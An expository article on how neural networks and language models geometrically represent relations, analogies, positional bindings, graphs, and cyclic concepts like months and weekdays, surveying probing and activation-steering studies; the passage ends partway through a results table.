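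Hinton trained the network on 100 facts for 1,500 passes, shrinking every weight slightly after each update so that only useful weights stayed large. He then tested it on the other four facts. In two runs from different random starting weights, the network got all four right the first time and three the second. Direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored wrong answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other people but never with the correct answer.

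One of the six person units mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the training facts stated these features. Most of the units ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two families had very similar activations. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because a relation word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the relation units was devoted to encoding the answer's sex.

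Every answer has to pass through the six person units, so the network certainly uses the code as a whole. But Hinton inferred each unit's role from the weight diagram and reported no experiment that changed a unit's activity. He could have asked the network for Colin's aunts while setting the nationality unit to its Italian value. If that unit encodes nationality, as it appears to, the network should name Gina and Angela, the aunts of Colin's Italian counterpart. The test results weakly support this, since for all four questions the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family.

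### A relation as a constant displacement

If one unit encodes nationality and the other units mostly don't depend on it, the step from an English person to their Italian counterpart is roughly the same for every pair. Word vectors made this kind of regularity famous. Programs such as word2vec produce these vectors by giving each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in text. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that "king − man + woman" gives a vector near that of "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. They also published a set of 19,544 analogy problems in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies and plurals, which became a standard test.

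A high score on that test can have other causes, as Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed. For the problem "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?", the method chooses the word $x$ whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the landing point:

$$\arg\max_x\ \cos(x,\ a^* - a + b).$$

Most studies exclude the three words in the question ($a$, $a^*$ and $b$) from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%, so the method without exclusions was right at most 2% of the time. In "man is to woman as king is to what?", $b$ is "king", so "king − man + woman" would usually return "king".

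With the exclusions, the method is choosing among the remaining neighbours of $b$, and the right answer is often the closest of them. Linzen measured how much of the score simpler rules could achieve on word2vec vectors trained with three sizes of context window:

| Words of context on each side | Full method | Nearest word to $b$ | Nearest word to $a^* + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 12% |
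| 5 | 60% | 24% | 31% |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 32% |

Accuracy varied widely between the categories behind these averages. For plurals, with the five-word window, the nearest word to $b$ was correct 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. Both scores are this high because a plural like "bananas" is already close to its singular. The full method always beat the simpler rules, though, so nearness does not explain the whole score. The vectors with the two-word window had the lowest overall score but gained the most from the offset, so they offer the best evidence for a constant displacement.

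Linzen also reversed the problems, which should make no difference if the relation is a constant displacement. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. A constant displacement cannot represent that relation exactly, because if the same displacement led from both Chicago and Peoria to Illinois, the two cities would have the same vector. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, even though each country has one. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), the method also finds fewer analogies as the related words become less similar.

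The failure of the literal method does not mean that the offsets have nothing in common. Suppose all the vectors have length one, and write $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$. The right answer $b^*$ beats $b$ only if

$$o_a \cdot o_b > \tfrac12 \lVert o_b\rVert^2 .$$

For offsets of equal length, this requires an angle of less than 60 degrees between them. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) breaks the score down in a similar way and concludes that the tested offsets are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space are almost always within about ten degrees of perpendicular, so a pair of offsets 70 degrees apart would fail the literal test but still be far more aligned than chance would produce.

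### Where the parallelograms come from

Several theories trace the shared direction to word statistics, since nearness cannot explain it. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derived conditions on co-occurrence under which word pairs form parallelograms. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proved an approximate version with explicit error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model of words and also explains how analogies depend on the number of dimensions.

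In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, written as $\alpha^{(k)} = \pm 1$. Each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. The quantity to explain is how much more often words $i$ and $j$ occur together than they would by chance, $M(i,j) = P(i,j)/P(i)P(j)$. In the simplest case, where both values of each attribute are equally common, this is a product with one factor per attribute:

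$$M(i,j) = \prod_k \big(1 + s_k\, \alpha_i^{(k)} \alpha_j^{(k)}\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the strength of attribute $k$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log M(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \alpha_i^{(k)} \alpha_j^{(k)}, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

Apart from the constant, the sum is the inner product of two vectors with coordinates $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha^{(k)}$. A method that chooses word vectors to reproduce $\log M$ by inner products therefore gives each attribute its own direction. Making a word royal moves its vector by $2\sqrt{\gamma_{\text{royal}}}$ along the royalty direction whether the word is male or female, so the parallelogram is exact.

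Vectors built from $M$ itself are worse at analogies. Multiplying out the product gives some coordinates that depend on two or more attributes. One such coordinate is $+1$ for "king" and "woman" but $-1$ for "man" and "queen". In this coordinate, "king" − "man" + "woman" gives $1 - (-1) + 1 = 3$, but "queen" has $-1$. Accuracy on analogies should therefore fall as the vectors include more of these coordinates, whereas with $\log M$ it should level off. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The logarithm gave consistently better accuracy, which levelled off as dimensions were added.

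The model also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies still work when every sentence pairing the related words is deleted. The vectors for "king" and "queen" depend on how each occurs with thousands of other words, so their co-occurrence with each other has little effect. With $d$ attributes there are $2^d$ words, and removing all the pairs for one attribute changes only $2^d$ of the $4^d$ entries in the co-occurrence table. On Wikipedia, deleting the pairs for an analogy category barely reduced accuracy on that category. In a simulation with twelve attributes, analogies still worked even with 85% of the words removed and noise added.

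Korchinski and colleagues give a reason to expect real displacements, but they do not overturn Linzen's measurements. Their parallelograms are exact only if attributes act independently, and they acknowledge that ambiguous words like "bank" and attributes arranged in hierarchies complicate their account. (Karkada and colleagues extend the statistical approach to curved shapes.) The researcher also adds and subtracts the vectors, so a solved analogy shows that the geometry matches the relation, but not that any network uses the displacement.

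### From arrows to linear maps

Hinton and Alberto Paccanaro later proposed a more flexible scheme, linear relational embedding, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe as a generalisation of vector differences. A relation holds between a subject $s$ and an object $o$ when

$$o \approx A s + b,$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ depend only on the relation. If $A$ leaves every vector unchanged, the relation is a constant displacement again. But $A$ can also rotate the space, as the step between weekdays requires, or flatten some directions, which allows Chicago and Peoria to have different vectors and the same state.

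Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that transformer language models approximate this scheme for some relations. For these relations, a single linear map approximately converts the model's activation for a subject into its representation of the object. For other relations, no such map works well, even when the model answers correctly. Like a probe, such a map counts as evidence only if it also works on new subjects.

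Some relations cannot fit a map of the form $As + b$, because such a map takes every parallelogram to another parallelogram, possibly a flattened one. Suppose that "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" form a parallelogram, and a relation assigns one object, $x$, to "king" and "woman" and a different object, $y$, to "man" and "queen". The images would then have to satisfy $x - y + x = y$, which requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same. A network could still compute such a relation with its nonlinear layers.

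### Facts found by their place in a list

A prompt can also state facts that the model has never seen, and the model then has to track which object belongs to whom. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that adding vectors is not enough to do this, because "a duck perched on a capybara" and "a capybara perched on a duck" would have the same sum. They survey schemes that solve the problem, many of which multiply each item's vector by a matrix for its role before adding.

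Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how language models find the right fact when a prompt states several. For a list like "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", he recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, first with a question about Alice and then with a question about Bob. He averaged the change over many lists to get a vector, much like the one from "man" to "king". This vector could be read as the difference between one person and another.

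The order of the facts turned out to determine the vector. Across 64 new pairs of names, the change had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original vector in the model Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.88 and 0.92 in models from the Gemma and Llama families. When Zhou swapped the two facts and asked the same pair of questions, the vector reversed, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. So it points from the first fact to the second, whoever they are about. He proposes that the activation $h$ for a question in context $C$ is approximately

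$$h = c_C + a_p ,$$

where $c_C$ depends on the context and $a_p$ is an address for the $p$-th fact that all contexts share.

In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact, so the order of facts differs from the order of names. In each model, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of such cases.

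Zhou then intervened. In new lists of four facts, he added the vector from one position to another while leaving the question unchanged, and counted how often the model gave the full answer belonging to the target fact:

| Change to the activation | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector averaged over other lists | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Exact change measured in the same list | 97% | 96% | 92% |
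| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The vector selects whatever the new list has at that position rather than food from the old lists, so the models use the address and not the contents of a fact. The gap between the first two rows, which is widest in Llama, shows that the question changes more than a shared address. The addresses are closer together further down the list, and vectors aimed at the more isolated addresses succeeded more often.

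The shared addresses work only in some of the later-middle layers. In Gemma, the success rate in one set of prompts fell from 44% at one layer to zero at the next, as the activation began to contain the answer. Zhou's prompts were mostly lists built from templates. In short paragraphs with varied verbs, the rates were 45%, 42% and 14%. Earlier work suggests that models also rely on the words themselves in long lists.

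A consistent direction between activations can therefore come from the layout of the prompts. If every prompt had listed Alice first, the averages would have formed an "Alice to Bob" direction that transferred to new sentences and steered the answers, but that label would have been wrong because the direction reflected the order of the prompt. Reordering the facts while keeping their meaning is a simple check for this, and a successful intervention does not make it less necessary.

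### A global map from memorised pairs

Facts learned in training can also give the entities themselves a more informative arrangement. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined in pairs by edges. As in Hinton's experiment, the training data consisted of separate facts about pairs. Unlike family relations, these edges followed no rule that would let the network infer one from the rest.

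A network could memorise the edges as a lookup table. It would give each node $u$ an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, nearly perpendicular to the others, and store the edges in a matrix $W$, so that the score for predicting node $v$ after node $u$ is

$$\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v).$$

The score is high for neighbours and low for all other pairs, however many steps apart they are. The simplest score in what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory is $\Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$, with no table between the two vectors. The vectors themselves must therefore encode the graph, and their arrangement also reflects how close two nodes are when no edge joins them.

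The main test used a star-shaped graph, with many separate paths of equal length running out from a central node. The network learned every edge in both directions. For three-quarters of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end. It was then tested on the remaining paths. If the network stored the edges as a lookup table, it would have to trace each path back through up to ten edges without outputting any intermediate steps, which is thought to be extremely hard to learn from the final answer alone. Yet transformers and Mamba networks, which have a different design, reached up to 100% accuracy on these unseen paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. In earlier research that put such graphs in the prompt instead, models failed even on tiny ones.

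The networks may have done this by comparing vectors. During training, the two ends of each path moved closer to each other than to the ends of other paths, so a network could choose the first node by similarity instead of tracing the path. The networks also could not learn the task when the vectors were frozen at their initial values, which is good evidence that the arrangement matters. A more direct test would be to move one end node's vector to another path's cluster in a trained network and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

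Noroozizadeh and colleagues then tried to explain why the arrangement appears, and ruled out four obvious reasons:

- The path-finding task does not force it, because the same clusters formed in networks trained only on edges.
- The networks had room for a lookup table. With the vectors of small graphs frozen, the same training set-up memorised every edge.
- The lookup table is not harder to find. On one small graph, training found it in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred.
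- The geometric version is not much more compact. For sparse graphs like the star, a lookup table is at most twice as complex by their measures.

In these experiments, the arrangement also appeared in wide networks without weight decay, so it does not require a narrow layer. Hinton's narrow layer is a natural explanation for his own result, since 24 people had to share six units.

A partial explanation comes from a simpler network that has one set of vectors and scores each pair of nodes by the inner product of their vectors. During training, the vectors settle along a few leading eigenvectors of the graph, which are patterns of values on the nodes that keep their shape when each node's value is replaced by the sum of its neighbours' values. On a ring of twelve nodes, each replacement multiplies a wave that rises and falls once around the ring by 1.73, and a wave that does so twice by 1.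 Four replacements carry information four edges away and make the first wave about nine times as large, while the second stays the same size. The first wave has a sine and a cosine version, and using these as coordinates puts the nodes on a circle in the right order, although training presented only neighbouring pairs. It is still not known why training selects so few patterns, or why deeper networks learn this arrangement rather than an available lookup table.

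The deeper networks can also produce a picture that looks like a failure, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. This happens when they learn a pattern of values that alternate between +1 and −1 around the same ring. These values are multiplied by −2, so this pattern is strong too. The simple network cannot represent it, but deeper ones can, and it helps them avoid predicting that a node is its own neighbour. Adding an edge from each node to itself usually made the zigzag disappear. When the zigzag is present, the global order may still exist in other directions, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest training a probe to find it.

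## Why months form circles, years form curves and cities form maps

Language models arrange the months in a circle, much as the networks in those experiments arranged a ring of twelve nodes, although nobody gives a language model a list of neighbouring months. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to how often words occur near each other in ordinary text. Their account also covers the curves that models form for years and the maps of places that researchers can extract from them.

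### The circles and maps that researchers found

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles with an automatic search. They took the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned for two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, grouped those that pointed in similar directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They scored each group on whether its dimensions seemed to form a single concept. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years all ranked in the top 28. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the concept was present, which set the circle's radius, so the shape is more like a cone.

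Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from these activations. In the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world that were not used in training them. The figure was 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places in New York City. For dates, it ranged from 75% for headlines to just under 90% for songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes did little better.

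A probe could draw a good world map even if the model represented only countries. If each country had its own direction, the probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each one and place every city at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a city's true location than it put the city itself. Leaving countries out raised this error from 7% to 16% in the largest model, compared with 50% for chance. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, since it could still be using regions that cross borders.

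### From word counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues start with word2vec and similar programs, known as word embedding models. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ in the text, and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other (within 16 words, with closer pairs counting for more). The normalised co-occurrence matrix is

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

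Each entry lies between −2 and 2. It is zero if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts and positive if they co-occur more often. It is close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, the quantity that explains why word analogies form parallelograms.

Training a word embedding model approximately amounts to finding vectors whose inner products reproduce $M^\star$ as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns of values on the words that the matrix only rescales. If $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the value of the $\mu$-th strongest pattern on word $i$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is its eigenvalue, then coordinate $\mu$ of the word's vector is

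$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|} .$$

When $i$ and $j$ are months, $M^\star_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December do. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes the entry. $C(d)$ denotes the entry for two months that are $d$ months apart.

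With this symmetry, the eigenvectors have to be waves. Give each month the value of a cosine that completes $n$ cycles in a year, so that it advances by $30n$ degrees per month. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over all the months. The months $d$ before and $d$ after a month at angle $\theta$ have the same weight, and their values add up to

$$\cos(\theta - 30^\circ nd) + \cos(\theta + 30^\circ nd) = 2\cos(30^\circ nd)\cos\theta .$$

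Each pair of months therefore contributes a multiple of the value at the month midway between them, and the result is the original wave multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so most eigenvalues come in pairs. Plotting the two waves against each other gives a circle, as on the ring of nodes.

### The twelve months in numbers

Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fall-off describes the counts well. Suppose that $C$ halves with each extra month, counting both ways round the year. Then $C(d)$ is about 1.00, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03 for intervals from zero to six months. With $q = \tfrac12$, the eigenvalue for $n$ cycles a year is

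$$\lambda_n = \frac{1-q^2}{1 - 2q\cos(30^\circ n) + q^2} = \frac{0.75}{1.25 - \cos(30^\circ n)} .$$

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Turn per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 (twice) | 43% | 30° |
| 2 | 1.00 (twice) | 22% | 60° |
| 3 | 0.60 (twice) | 13% | 90° |
| 4 | 0.43 (twice) | 10% | 120° |
| 5 | 0.35 (twice) | 8% | 150° |
| 6 | 0.33 (once) | 4% | 180° |

PCA removes the constant pattern, which has an eigenvalue of 3, when it subtracts the mean. The first two components are then the sine and cosine that repeat once a year, and they put the months on a circle in calendar order. The next two form a smaller circle that the months go round twice, so January and July coincide on it. Adding one of these coordinates as a third dimension makes the first circle rise and fall twice, bending it into a saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle crisp. These higher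 harmonics produce the "ripples" in three-dimensional plots.

The flat circle exaggerates how much closer the model places neighbouring months than distant ones. In the two-dimensional plot, January is 3.9 times as far from July as from February. In all eleven dimensions, the ratio is only 1.4, because the higher harmonics separate neighbours almost as much as opposites. If every pair of months appeared together equally often, all eleven eigenvalues would be the same and no circle would stand out.

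### Open sequences and maps

The years have no wrap-around, so whole cycles no longer fit. Place the years on a scale from −1 to 1 and let $C$ fall as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$. The components are still waves, alternating between $\sin(kx)$ and $\cos(kx)$ minus its average. But the ends of the sequence now determine the frequencies, through $\tan k = -\sigma k$ for the sines and

$$\tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2}$$

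for the cosines. Each component has eigenvalue $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. If $\sigma = 1$, so that $C$ falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half the period, the first four components are these:

| Component | Waves across the sequence | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9% |
| 4 | 2.02 | 6% |

The frequencies are all different, so there are no pairs and no circle. The first two components form an arch whose ends curl inwards. As $\sigma$ grows, the wave counts approach ½, 1, 1½ and 2, exactly the waves that PCA finds in a random walk. So the arch of years really is the shape that any similarity of this kind would produce, and Karkada and colleagues add an explanation of where the similarity comes from. (An exponential also falls in proportion to distance at short range, so the theorem relating path length to distance does not cover the full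 curve.)

Places vary in two directions, so the strongest patterns are waves that change slowly across the map. Because places are irregularly spaced, there is no exact formula for these patterns, but a computer can find the eigenvectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance and compared the resulting patterns with those in word vectors, a text embedding model and Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The patterns matched well after the researchers dropped Gemma's strongest one, which separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

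Waves also explain why linear probes can read off years and coordinates. A probe can add up sine waves to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and each extra frequency improves the approximation. For a long sequence that wraps round, Karkada and colleagues' formula gives a remaining squared error of 39% with one frequency, 11% with five and 6% with ten. The bound falls more slowly on a map, where halving it takes about four times as many components, compared with twice as many for a sequence. Decoding latitude with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model stores latitude on its own axis. Modell fitted a curve to Gurnee and Tegmark's data on release years and a curved surface to their data on US places.

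### Predicted and measured shapes

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted words in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, estimated the rate of decay from the counts, and derived the shapes from that rate. The predicted circle, arch and higher-order loops closely resembled those in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B. The theory correctly predicted the components' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes, because the real $M^\star$ has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

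The comparison with Gemma is the more demanding of the two because Gemma learned from different text by a different method. Karkada and colleagues computed their word vectors directly from $M^\star$, so agreement there confirms the symmetry and the exponential decay, but the eigenvectors were almost bound to match. However, the match with Gemma rests mainly on comparing plots, and another source of smooth similarity between neighbouring months would give the same circle. Training a language model on text with altered co-occurrences would be a more direct test.

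The shapes are distorted where the theory's assumption of symmetry fails, as one would expect. "May" sits off the circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it is out of place when the prompt is just the name of the month, but when "The month of the year is" comes before the name, it moves into position through the layers. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's many articles about them break the symmetry.

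*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the month analysis on a smaller sample of Wikipedia and measured how well the predictions held. The interval between months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The median turn per month was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, against predictions of 30° and 60°. Across both circles, the predicted and measured positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

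The theory also extends to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two major or minor chords occur together depends mostly on their musical relationship, whatever the key. The theory therefore predicts that the chords will form two interleaved circles, one major and one minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted positions matched those from the chorales with a cosine similarity of 0.98. A small transformer trained on chord sequences arranged the chords in the same way.

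For stars, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. Earlier work had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues also predicted higher harmonics, like the second circle for months, and found them in five of seven models. Their evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. They found a rough version of it in four star guides, but they had picked those guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word counts tracked positions in the sky, so some of the agreement comes from the selection.

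The theory of word vectors predicts where the words go, but not whether a model uses the space between them. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, the dates filled the gaps between the months. The gaps between weekdays may be empty. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that adding a clock time to a sentence moved a weekday by at most 6.3° around the circle in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In ordinary web text, the weekdays formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days. Engels and colleagues had used similar small shifts in Mistral 7B as evidence that the weekday circle represents continuous time, and these results weaken that evidence.

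### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months occur together, and word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order. This suggests that the circle doesn't come only from that information. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but in practice they edited the matrix $M^\star$. They set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for all pairs of months, which makes those 144 entries zero, and left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix alone. The inner products between months even came close to the deleted values.

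The other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues found that the months together with only ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help, because their use does not vary with the season.

Their explanation treats the time of year as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ in which it is most common, and its probability at time $t$ is

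$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on either side. If the words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\big(1 + \tilde K(t_i - t_j)\big),$$

where $\tilde K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over the year. The co-occurrence of two words then depends only on how far apart their seasons are, so the symmetry follows from the model and need not be a separate assumption.

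Suppose that 1,000 words have seasons spread evenly through the year, and that each word's frequency follows a cosine, 50% above average at its peak and 50% below six months later. Then $\tilde K$ is a cosine with amplitude 0.125, and the two eigenvalues for the once-a-year pattern are each about 62.5. The entries between pairs of months form a 12-by-12 block whose largest eigenvalue is only 0.75. Deleting this block therefore changes the seasonal pattern very little, and the months keep their places in it through their entries with the other words.

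Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the edited matrix exactly would reproduce its zeros. With fewer dimensions, they keep only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal one is among them because so many words share it. Korchinski and colleagues explain in much the same way why word analogies survive the deletion of related pairs. Karkada and colleagues show that a combined model can have circles and parallelograms in perpendicular subspaces.

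### The same shape with and without reasoning

A word embedding model is a table of vectors that does no calendar arithmetic and isn't trained to, yet its months form a circle. A circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has an algorithm for calendars. Engels and colleagues found weekday and month circles in GPT-2, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 about months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

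Gurnee and Tegmark present their maps as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics, but they also cite earlier studies that recovered rough maps from word co-occurrence, including one of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies linear probes to averaged word vectors for many of the places Gurnee and Tegmark used. The typical error was around 3,000 kilometres, and within a single country the correlation between predicted and true coordinates was at most 0.13. Simple word statistics therefore give a coarse map of the world but hardly any of the detail within countries. Richer statistics might account for more of the detail in Llama-2, but tests on these vectors cannot establish that.

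A model may still use a shape that it got from the data. Moving forward by $m$ months means rotating by $30m$ degrees on the first month circle and $60m$ degrees on the second, so a network that learned these rotations could use them to do calendar arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues say that the representations matter because models use them. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7b whose activation tracks the release dates of artworks. Holding it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

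Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have month circles and answer most of the month questions correctly. Interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that the models use the circles to answer. But a model can have a circle and answer correctly without using the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues, who report that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

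## Changing a model's answers by moving along its weekday circle

If a model uses its weekday circle, moving an activation to another point on the circle should change the answer. Engels and colleagues tested this by moving the activation at the word that names the starting day, while Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation at the end of the question, just before the model answers.

### Writing a different day onto the circle

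Engels and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29.

To change Monday to Thursday, the researchers took the activation at the word "Monday", reduced it to its first five principal components, and fitted a linear probe that placed the seven days evenly around a circle. They then moved the activation to Thursday's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts, because other traces of "Monday" could have counteracted the change. Thursday's position was calculated, so the method didn't need an activation from a Thursday prompt.

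In early layers, moving the activation to Thursday's position on the weekday circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. This stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

A probe can place any seven points on a ring, so Engels and colleagues also fitted the circle inside the plane that their sparse autoencoder search had found. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving along this circle put the new answer 2.01 logits ahead of the original (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. The new answer was therefore about 7 times as probable as the original with the plane and 13 times with the probe. At layer 6, however, the plane gave the new answer a lead of 2.32 logits, while the ordinary probe from layer 8 only brought it level with the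 original.

They then tried positions inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the top-scoring answer, so a map of the answers would divide into seven wedges whether the model represents a continuous circle or seven separate days.

### Adding without rotating

These interventions show that the model's later computation gets the starting day from the circle, but not that the model adds two days by rotating the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

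The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the subspaces that hold the two inputs and the answer. The inputs combine at the final token in layer 18. When they inserted the relevant subspace's contents from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they inserted the contents from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting some answers too high by exactly 100) and never named a month.

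The model also represented sums of 3 and 15 differently, although both lead to March. Rotation around a twelve-month circle would have put them at the same point. The model does use circles for the addition, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. A circle of answers in calendar order appears at the final token only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the sum. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral, so it might still use rotation.

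### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues studied this later circle, also in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the final token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They kept the first 64 principal components and averaged the activations that shared a correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday's centroid. They then fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through all seven centroids.

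They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities of the seven days, with an eighth entry for all other tokens. They then took the square root of each probability, which makes the straight-line distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ proportional to the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\rVert .$$

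If the model were always certain, every pair of days would be at distance 1 and the outputs would form no circle. They form a circle because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days. For example, if each output gave 90% to the right day and 5% to each neighbour, days one, two and three apart would have distances of 0.76, 0.97 and 1.

Distances along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly with distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well.

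To test for a causal link, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the final activation with each of 50 points on a path between two centroids. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When it followed the straight line, probability jumped from Monday to Thursday. In some of their tests, unrelated tokens near the middle of the line even received more probability than any single concept value. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers found the nearest point $q$ on the output curve to each output $p$ and added up

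$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

over the 50 points. They call this total the energy, and a lower value means more natural outputs.

They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, starting from the straight line and adjusting 32 components. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the resulting path lay exactly on the activation curve. They repeated all three tests on questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages:

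| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line | $R^2$, search | $R^2$, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
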